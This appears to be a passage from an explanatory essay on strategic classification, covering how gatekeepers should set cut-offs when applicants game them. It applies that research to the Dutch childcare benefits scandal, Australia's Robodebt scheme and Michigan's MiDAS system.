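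When some people can raise their scores further than others, a gatekeeper can also wrongly reject qualified people despite knowing exactly how far each person can go. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied a gatekeeper that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can game it more easily. Suppose that everyone with a true score of 0.5 or more is qualified, and that advantaged people can add up to 0.3 to their score while disadvantaged people can add up to 0.15. A cut-off of 0.8 would sort the advantaged group perfectly, and a cut-off of 0.65 would sort the disadvantaged group perfectly. At 0.7, the gatekeeper accepts unqualified advantaged people with true scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and rejects qualified disadvantaged people with true scores from 0.5 to 0.55. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan proved that a gatekeeper trying to minimise its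 errors will make only these two kinds of error.

Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave some of its members worse off. In one of the paper's examples, a gatekeeper that offers no subsidy chooses a cut-off of 0.398 and accepts every qualified member of the group. If it can offer a subsidy, it does best to pay 44% of the group's costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. It then rejects qualified members with scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those it still accepts pay more than before, despite the subsidy. By the paper's formulas, a member with a score of 0.35 spends 99% of the benefit's value, up from 47%. Some members of the advantaged group also lose, and only the gatekeeper gains.

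The higher cut-off causes the harm, so a gatekeeper can avoid it by offering the subsidy without raising the cut-off. The effect also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models people who can either improve their features or merely manipulate them, with a subsidy that lowers only the cost of real improvement. As the subsidy grows, the social costs of both groups fall towards zero, and so does the gap between them.

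### How much gaming should a gatekeeper expect?

The cut-off of 0.8 is right only if applicants know the rule and raise their scores exactly as far as benefits them. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for signs of this behaviour. If borrowers gamed their credit scores this precisely, the scores would show a gap just below a lender's cut-off and a cluster exactly on it. FICO data from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, a common cut-off on the usual 300 to 850 scale. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did cluster at the pass mark, but because teachers raised marks that fell just short. The cluster disappeared after the marking process was reformed.

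The assumption that applicants game the rule perfectly is the worst one for honest people. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared it with a wide range of other assumptions under which nobody spends more than the benefit is worth, and none led the gatekeeper to choose a rule with a higher social burden. When the researchers assumed that people aim at the cut-off but make random errors, the best cut-off was lower. A gatekeeper that overestimates how well applicants can game its rule will therefore ask too much of honest people.

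Even when people game perfectly, a small gain in accuracy can put a much larger burden on honest applicants. Milli and colleagues showed that a range of cut-offs may be stable, meaning the gatekeeper has no reason to change the cut-off given how people already behave. In the example with evenly spread applicants, every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.8 is stable. At 0.65, the gatekeeper judges 73% of applicants correctly instead of 75%, while the social burden is 31% of the benefit's value instead of 57%. A gatekeeper that cares even moderately about honest applicants would accept the slightly lower accuracy to reduce their burden.

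### The case for reacting less

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, go further and argue that relying less on data that people manipulate can make decisions more accurate. In their model, a decision-maker such as a search engine wants to know a website's true relevance, η, but sees only its apparent relevance, *x*. The site's ranking is *βx* plus a constant, so *β* measures how strongly the ranking reacts to the data. Website owners inflate their apparent relevance more when the ranking reacts more strongly:

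*x* = η + *mβγ*.

Here *γ* is the owner's skill at gaming and *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate in general. Because skill varies, a high *x* may belong to a relevant site or to a skilful owner, and the two become harder to tell apart as *β* increases.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case where *m* is 1 and relevance and skill vary equally and independently. A naive search engine, fitted only to data from before anyone had a reason to game, sets *β* at 1. By their formula, its average squared error is then at least as large as it would be without using the data. If the search engine keeps re-estimating *β* from new data as owners adjust, *β* settles at about 0.68, the best value for the data produced under that rule. But the most accurate choice is about 0.59, where the average squared error is about 9% lower than at 0.68 and each owner spends about 25% less on gaming.

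The reason is that errors have two sources. Gaming blurs the data, and the rule may fail to make the best use of them. When *β* is 0.68, the second kind of error is zero. Because this is a minimum, a small cut in *β* adds almost no error of this kind, but it reduces gaming and makes the data noticeably clearer. The gain therefore outweighs the loss until *β* has fallen some way below 0.68.

This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues, whose most accurate gatekeeper chooses the highest of the stable cut-offs. The results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about people. If gaming is equally hard for everyone, it leaves applicants in the same order, and a higher cut-off completely undoes its effect. If some people are much better at gaming than others, the order becomes unreliable, and no cut-off can restore it. Fraud looks more like the second case, since an organised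 gang is far more skilled than a first-time claimant.

The two papers also mean different things by a strong reaction. Frankel and Kartik consider graded decisions that are linear in the data, not a choice between acceptance and rejection. A flatter rule treats people with low scores better and people with high scores worse, so it isn't more lenient on average. The lesson for a benefit agency is to give less weight to easily faked evidence and relatively more to evidence that is hard to fake. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history, and less on how much of their available credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

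Their result reverses if the decision-maker values skill at gaming for its own sake, as a college might if pupils who are good at preparing for tests also do well in its courses. In the worked example, reacting more strongly becomes better once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to measure. This exception hardly applies to fraud, because the gatekeeper doesn't want to reward skill at deception. A government that also cares about what its citizens spend on gaming should react even less than one that cares only about accuracy.

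### Who can keep such a promise?

Reacting less works only if people believe the gatekeeper will stick to it. Once the search engine has set *β* at 0.59 and owners have cut back on gaming, its data are cleaner and would justify a *β* of 0.74. If it then raises *β* to that level, owners will learn to expect the increase and start gaming again.

Frankel and Kartik argue that a dominant institution can keep to such a rule more easily than one with many competitors. A large search engine shapes how websites behave, so it gains from restraint. A single bank among many has little effect on how borrowers manage their credit scores, so if it uses those scores less than its rivals do, it makes worse loans and gets nothing in return. A competitive market will therefore tend to react too strongly unless a government intervenes or the competitors act together.

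A benefit agency has no competitors, which should make it easier to keep a promise to underuse evidence. But that promise is hard to defend after a fraud, when a minister may ask why officials ignored a warning sign in their own data. One way to protect the promise is to have someone else process the data. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) analyses an intermediary that combines several features into one score and gives the decision-maker only that score. The best score gives some features less weight than they seem to deserve, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more. The decision-maker prefers this to seeing all the data because it cannot misuse details it never receives.

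### Softer cut-offs

A gatekeeper that must either accept or reject can still react less sharply by using a lottery near the cut-off. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies a planner who hands out a limited number of places, such as public housing or college seats, and cares about both applicants' welfare and choosing the most deserving. When a sizeable share of applicants can get a place, the planner should randomise among those around the cut-off, so that exaggerating is no longer worthwhile. Those applicants gain, and so do people slightly above them, who no longer have to spend as much to stand out. The drawback is that places match merit slightly less well.

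In the earlier example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at an apparent merit of 0.35 to certainty at 0.65. Raising apparent merit then means spending at least as much as the extra chance of acceptance is worth, so nobody gains by gaming, and honest people who cannot or will not game are no longer at a disadvantage. An applicant at 0.6 spends nothing and is accepted five times out of six. With a cut-off of 0.8, the same applicant would spend two thirds of the benefit's value to be certain of acceptance. Under the gradual rule, the gatekeeper judges about 74% of applicants correctly, compared with 75% under the cut-off, and rejects about 26% of qualified people, compared with 25%.

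The lottery fails if attackers can game the system more easily than the gatekeeper thinks. The gatekeeper must also commit to it, because once applicants stop gaming, the gatekeeper can see who is more likely to be qualified and will be tempted to accept them outright. And an official must tell some deserving applicants that they lost by chance. But a fixed cut-off is also hard to defend as fair, since it can accept one person and reject another who is almost identical. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) reports that fixed cut-offs inherently violate the principle that similar people should be treated similarly.

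A gatekeeper can also reveal only part of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the gatekeeper announces several possible rules and privately picks one. Applicants change their features only if they can satisfy all the rules. For any given rule, adding alternatives can never reduce the burden, because applicants have more conditions to meet. But a gatekeeper that designs the rule and the alternatives together may find a less demanding combination. In one simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a fully public rule to 99.2% with three possible rules, and the burden fell. In another, the burden fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. These results assume that applicants always prepare for the worst case, but real people may gamble on one of the rules.

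A gatekeeper could also send doubtful cases for manual review instead of deciding them immediately. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) proved in *When In Doubt, Abstain* that this option, used optimally, never leaves the gatekeeper worse off. It can also deter gaming, because an applicant has to look clearly qualified to be accepted immediately. But in their main example, qualified people just above the original threshold must now game the system to clear the higher one. When review is easy for the gatekeeper and gaming is fairly hard, the best policy deters every unqualified applicant from gaming, and the only people who still game were qualified from the start.

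## Did real fraud cause the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

In the models so far, gatekeepers choose a rule to suit the attackers they face. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is not a clear example of this. The tax authority did tighten its checks on benefits in 2013 after a real fraud, but the rule that caused most of the harm was already four years old, and the parents it ruined had nothing to do with the fraudsters.

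For years the authority ordered parents to repay whole years of childcare allowance over small errors and treated many parents as cheats. Two parliamentary inquiries reconstructed what happened. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) covers what ministers and senior officials knew and decided. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), whose title means roughly "blind to people and justice", covers how the state came to fight fraud in this way. Both accounts may need correcting. In spring 2026 the finance ministry rediscovered a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reported that, as of September, nobody had established whether officials had deliberately kept documents from the inquiries.

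### Full repayment for small errors

Childcare allowance, introduced in 2005, covers part of a family's childcare costs. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases, but the cabinet refused. According to the 2020 House of Representatives committee's summary, the cabinet argued that the benefits department had to run like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

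Politicians also wanted the new system running quickly. Until 2011 the department's computers were so poor that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. This gave fraudsters an opportunity, and it meant that an honest parent who made a mistake might hear about it long after spending the money on childcare.

In 2009 the tax authority investigated De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose clients paid little or no personal contribution. The government's own lawyer advised it to lower these parents' allowances case by case. He called a harsher reading of the law, which set the allowance at zero, "arguable". The department chose the harsher reading, and the Council of State upheld it. The department then applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

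Marseille, a law professor, told the committee about a proportionate alternative. If a parent received €10,000 and could not account for 10% of the personal contribution, the parent would repay €1,000. He was convinced that the courts would have accepted this. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the full €10,000. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

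All of this came before the fraud of 2013, as did the political demand for toughness. The coalition agreement of 2010 promised to recover every wrongly paid benefit. That year parliament asked the government to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies instead of the parents they had deceived. The minister answered that parents could sue the agency themselves, but De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier. In late 2012 officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, that the repayments would be about as large as a normal annual salary. Weekers wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions. Then the Council of State again ruled for full repayment, his officials told him he had no legal alternative, and in early 2013 he gave in.

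### What the fraud of 2013 changed

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed what became known as the "Bulgarian fraud". A Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing benefit and healthcare allowance, but not childcare allowance. The reported loss was €5.6 million. The department paid first and checked later, so the gang did not need a sophisticated disguise.

The most direct response was to check more applications before paying, especially from people the tax authority had no record of. This addressed the weakness the gang had used. Weekers told parliament that the measures could affect law-abiding citizens, for instance by making them wait longer for their money. A new requirement of one bank account number per application did delay payments to many people, and he resigned afterwards, in early 2014.

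Other responses went much further. In May 2013 the head of the tax authority, Peter Veld, set up an anti-fraud management team. In June the cabinet formed an anti-fraud committee under the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also in response to fraud involving student grants and personal care budgets. In February 2014 the management team lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious" doubt to "reasonable" doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits department, testified that his staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he had believed fraud was very widespread.

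These decisions are the best evidence that a real attack made this gatekeeper stricter. Some politicians saw the danger. In late 2013 Rutte's committee softened a letter to parliament, adding that honest errors differ from fraud and that any action should be proportionate. But the 2020 inquiry found that the committee had almost no influence over what the benefits department did.

### One suspect agency, hundreds of parents

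In August 2013 the management team created the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to catch "facilitators", people who organise fraud for others. A CAF case began with a tip from tax staff or from an outside body such as a municipal health service. CAF might then visit childminders and the agency that employed or placed them. It could not stop benefits itself, so it sent a recommendation to the benefits department.

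The department often responded by stopping the allowance of every client of the suspected agency. Until mid-2016 it widely used a "soft stop", which set a future date for ending the payments and gave parents until then to prove their entitlement. Parents had to send a large number of documents, which staff checked with zero tolerance, and one missing item could make a parent repay several years of allowance. The department took far too long to handle objections, and the officials who handled them were not independent of those who had made the first decision.

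The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned an agency called Dadim. A municipal health service had sent two warnings about it in 2011, and the team visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. Investigators did not inspect the agency's records until late May. Tax detectives and prosecutors then concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. By December 2019 the government had compensated 280 of 287 CAF 11 parents. This would be hard to explain if most of them had been fraudsters, though it does not prove that each of their claims was correct in every detail.

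Officials had assumed that. Hans Blokpoel, who led the CAF, told the management team in February 2014 that 80% of the clients in its cases were "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for these figures and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer along with guilty ones. Veld accepted the approach anyway. The team resolved to inform politicians about the dilemma, but the item stayed on its action list for a long time and then disappeared. Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers, could not remember hearing about it.

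The officials assumed an 80/20 split between guilty and innocent families, so stopping 302 allowances would hit about 60 innocent families. They used evidence about an agency in place of evidence about each parent. Stopping allowances for a whole group rejects every honest member, so the wrongful-rejection rate within that group is 100%. The 80/20 ratio affects only how many honest people are rejected.

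The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, approved a project that used parents against agencies more openly. The project was meant to drive bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose paperwork contained errors. The planners already knew that about 80% of agencies kept no timesheets, so they could expect to find errors almost everywhere. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, testified that he had not realised he was approving repayment demands as a weapon.

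### The label that blocked a payment plan

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal repayment plan, under which they paid what they could afford for two years. After that they made no more payments, although the authority could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax rebates for another three years.

The authority refused these plans to parents it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the parent in Marseille's example, that was about €417 a month. The chair of the second inquiry spoke of letters demanding €125,000 when he presented its findings, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. Over 24 months, that would be more than €5,200 a month. Parents who fell behind could lose their cars or homes, and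 being labelled malicious or grossly negligent could also shut them out of debt counselling.

Between 2012 and 2019 officials attached the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes both cases without clear evidence of malice or negligence and cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or told the parents what they were. It therefore shows how rarely officials could justify the label by the standards of 2020, not how many of these people were innocent.

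Some of the scandal had little to do with fraudsters. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000, without checking any of them, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The 2020 inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

### What the algorithm did

The checks before payment relied on a risk-classification model. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, so it may also have learned from staff's past mistakes. The model used several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications. An official then examined each one by hand and could ask for more documents.

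One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and that it had lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The 2024 House of Representatives inquiry concluded more broadly that flaws in risk-based checking had made certain groups more likely to be suspected.

Officials and judges, not the model, turned a missing signature into a debt of €10,000 through their reading of the law. The CAF 11 case also began with tips and visits, not with the model. The management team did link the two systems in February 2014, when it made CAF files one of the sources for selecting risky applicants. A check does limited harm if the worst likely outcome is a correction. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the same check could cost a family a year's allowance, so any bias in choosing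 whom to check became far more damaging.

It is unknown how much of the total harm began with the model. The 2020 inquiry described CAF cases, repayment and labelling, but its remit excluded risk profiles and nationality, so its account cannot answer this question.

### A target of €25 million a year

By the end of summer 2013 the finance ministry had drawn up a "business case" for tackling benefit fraud. The department would receive €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that money every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. It hired about 100 full-time staff from April 2014, and its managers ran the organisation on this basis until 2019.

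Unlike a response to attackers, the savings target would have remained even if all the fraudsters had given up. The department would still have had to find €25 million every year, more than four times the reported loss from the Bulgarian fraud. Blankestijn said that "fraud business case" had been a poor name and that the savings came from regular work, such as turning down applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. But when refusals are counted as savings, the total also includes wrongly refused applications until somebody corrects them.

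Checks done to meet the target then took staff away from correcting wrong decisions. Agaath Cleyndert took over the department in December 2018, and on her second day she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the people who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks to complete the business case.

The idea of paying for checks out of their proceeds also predated the fraud. Veld testified that he already had an outline of a similar plan before the first Rutte cabinet took office in 2010. The 2024 inquiry concluded that business cases had given agencies an incentive to look for fraud "even where none existed".

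Saving money may have mattered less to ministers than to the managers who had to meet the target. A separate law on benefit fraud, in force since January 2013, was also supposed to bring in €25 million a year from childcare allowance. Asscher testified that this was a small sum in the middle of an economic crisis, and that his real worry at the time was that too few parents were using the allowance.

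### The victims and the bill

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023. The finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), counts 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* gave nearly the same figures, 44,000 victims out of about 70,000 applicants.

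Every recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. About 60% of them received that minimum, and the average was about €40,400, according to the government's written answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of €11.6 billion made available.

That is more than 1,200 times the reported loss from the Bulgarian fraud. The comparison is a little unfair, because that loss came from one gang and there was other fraud, and because the cost of redress includes debt relief and family support. But the cost of redress is also far more than the €150 million the department would have recouped if it had met its target in full every year from 2014 to 2019. That sum was only meant to cover the cost of the checks.

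The scandal's cost to the state may still rise. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) contains questions from three members of parliament to the government about a ruling published on 25 November 2026. In that ruling, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a victim of the scandal.

### Would it have happened without the fraud?

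If attackers caused the tightening, the new measures should be at least loosely related to what the attackers did, but only one of the main measures is closely related to it.

| Measure | When it began | Connection with the Bulgarian fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full repayment for small errors | 2009 | None |
| Stopping the allowances of an agency's clients as a group | Before 2013, with wide use until mid-2016 | The fraud led to the CAF, which supplied more cases |
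| Refusing payment plans for malice or gross negligence | By 2012 | None |
| More checks before payment | 2013 | Closed the gap the gang had used |
| Business case of €25 million a year | 2013 | The fraud provided the occasion, but the idea was older |
| Stopping benefits on "reasonable" doubt | 2014 | Followed from the pressure to tackle fraud |

Asking a parent for a childminder's timesheets does not stop a gang from inventing an address, but officials also had reasons to suspect fraud in childcare itself. When Weekers took office in 2010, his briefing file described the allowance as especially susceptible to fraud. According to the file, many of the irregularities at De Appelbloesem were malicious, but smooth-talking intermediaries had deceived some of the parents. Yet CAF investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to a prosecution. Either there were fewer organised fraudsters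 than officials believed or the team was bad at proving its cases, and either way it lacked good grounds for stopping the clients' allowances.

The fraud still mattered because it gave officials a reason to search harder, and on weaker suspicion, in a system that already ruined parents for small errors. If the department had adopted proportionate repayment in 2009, the same wave of checks would mostly have meant that honest parents got their allowance late or lost part of it. Some parents would have been ruined even without the fraud, because Weekers had agreed to full repayment in the De Appelbloesem case before the gang made the news.

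Underestimating *R*, the harm done by a wrongful rejection, helps explain how a minister could approve all this. Weekers had told parliament that the harm was a longer wait, but some parents ended up owing as much as a year's salary. A gatekeeper that underestimates *R* so badly will become too strict even if it judges the attackers correctly.

The way the policy ended also suggests that fraudsters were not what kept it going. The National Ombudsman criticised the CAF 11 case in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its own reading of the law, and in December the cabinet introduced proportionate repayment. Neither inquiry shows that the threat from fraud had fallen in the meantime. The 2024 House of Representatives committee found that politicians and the press had themselves driven the earlier push for toughness.

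### Redress and new fraud in 2026

The redress scheme also has to separate valid claims from invalid ones, and it has wrongly rejected some parents and wrongly accepted others. Its quick first test wrongly excluded 14,805 parents, who were recognised as victims after a fuller assessment. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 others. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, which draw on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored several warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

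If NRC is right, the scheme paid at least €600 million to people who were not victims, and at most about 24,000 of those recognised were real victims, which would still be a very large number of families.

Part of the disagreement may lie in what counts as a victim. The finance ministry's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the covering letter to its progress report, mentions parents recognised as victims who did in principle owe the money but whom the authority had wrongly refused a payment plan. Applicants who were unsuccessful or wrongly recognised were not necessarily dishonest. A parent who once had to repay an allowance could easily believe that they qualified, especially after a national scandal over such repayments.

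The weakness that the Bulgarian gang exploited partly remains. The department still pays every allowance as an advance, before it has settled the final entitlement (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). More than six million households depended on the system in 2025, when it was due to pay out about €22 billion. In 2026 the government announced tighter checks after a €6.7 million fraud involving DigiD, the login for Dutch government websites. That sum is close to the one that set off the 2013 response. Tighter checks may again make honest people wait, but since December 2019 a small error in a childcare claim should no longer cost a parent the whole allowance.

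## Were Robodebt and MiDAS responses to fraudsters at all?

Unlike the Dutch crackdown of 2013, the Robodebt and MiDAS scandals did not begin with a gang of fraudsters. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits based on a calculation about past income. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, was software that accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Politicians and officials presented both as ways to protect public money from cheats. But both systems would have gone wrong even if nobody had tried to outwit them, because they made the same arithmetic mistake.

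### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The tax office has only the total an employer paid over a longer period, which may be a whole financial year. To compare the two records, Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

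Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and draws benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights, and her employer correctly reports paying her A$26,000. Averaging spreads that income over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each and to have hidden A$13,000. If an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit to zero, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500. A 10% penalty raises the bill to A$7,150, even though she owes nothing.

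Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in almost exactly this position. She worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit, but the system averaged her wages over all twelve months.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. A researcher analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme and reported on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that very few recipients had such steady earnings. Among those who had earnings, the share with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights when their earnings differed from their own average by more than A$200. The method could not distinguish cheats from honest casual workers, regardless of how many cheats there were.

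### A plan to save money

Robodebt began as the "PAYG Clean Up", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. PAYG, or pay-as-you-go, is the system through which Australian employers withhold income tax. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments that officials suspected were due to under-reported wages.

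The overview of the royal commission's 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the political background. The government elected in 2013 had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. It expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching income records. The package also contained a separate anti-fraud taskforce with police officers on secondment. Politicians often mentioned the two measures together, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". But the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that the evidence before her showed fraud in the welfare system to be "miniscule".

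The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax and benefit records for years. Each year it chose about 20,000 files with discrepancies for manual review, starting with those most likely to contain a large overpayment. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as the department had reviewed. The planners seem to have assumed that there would be a similar number of debts. Holmes pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

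In effect, the department greatly lowered its threshold for acting on suspected overpayments. It had already acted on its strongest suspicions and would now act on hundreds of thousands of weaker ones, among which real overpayments were probably rarer or smaller. The department had to do this to meet its savings target, even if recipients had not changed their behaviour.

### Recipients had to disprove the debt

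In the old reviews, an officer had to establish that there was a debt. The officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more precise figures. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who received a letter instructing them to go online and explain the difference between their employer's figure and their own. If they did not reply, or could not explain it, the system averaged their income and issued a debt.

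This reversal of the burden of proof was especially harsh because the questions concerned earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients had moved and never got the letter. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would issue most debts without hearing from the recipient.

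Even replying could be risky. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their employer's annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

The scheme's speed made its mistakes far more harmful. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. It could not have sent that many if an officer had checked each case, and the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

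### Ignored warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

By early 2017, the press was running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry. Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who said that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed to deal with it. In a report that April, the Ombudsman accepted the scheme's rules, and ministers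 then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in a number of cases its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised or acted on.

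In 2019, two recipients, Amato and Masterton, took their cases to the Federal Court. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

Faulty inference explains why the debts were wrong, but not why the scheme continued for so long. If officials had simply misunderstood the data, they could have stopped when their own lawyers or the tribunal objected. Holmes described how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

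### The cost and the consequences

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry's report, estimated that Robodebt had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its ruling on a class action, put the total at at least A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,100 per person. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of those people.

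These debts had no proper legal basis, but some people in the group may still have been overpaid. About 13,000 people in the class action had paid more than they owed, so they may have owed something. Another 202,000 were not eligible for compensation because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they provided. The scheme therefore found some real overpayments when it used real evidence. We cannot calculate a wrongful-rejection rate from its totals, because nobody worked out what each of the 433,000 people really owed.

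The 2021 ruling approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge called the affair a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the first settlement and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme, where that death caused the illness.

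About 125,000 people registered for a share, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the A$1.7 billion the whole package was supposed to save. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (October 2026), fixed payments should go out by March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

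Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither of them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018.

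Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argued that the investigation had vindicated his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but the royal commission found that it had done so in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically, without that agreement.

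### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan has not published the rules MiDAS followed, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs them from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched the records of claimants and employers for discrepancies. If a worker said she had been laid off and her employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, the system treated the employer's account as correct.

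MiDAS also averaged wages. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February and claiming unemployment benefits. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he had no job. This was the same error as in Australia, but over a quarter instead of a year.

After flagging a case, the system posted a questionnaire to the claimant's account on the benefits website and allowed 10 days for a reply. Many people looked at that account only while they were receiving benefits, and the system could flag claims up to six years old. The system then sent a letter with a finding of fraud, sometimes to an old address. After another 30 days, the right to appeal expired and the state could start taking money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that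 most cases from 2013 to 2015 had gone through the whole process without human review.

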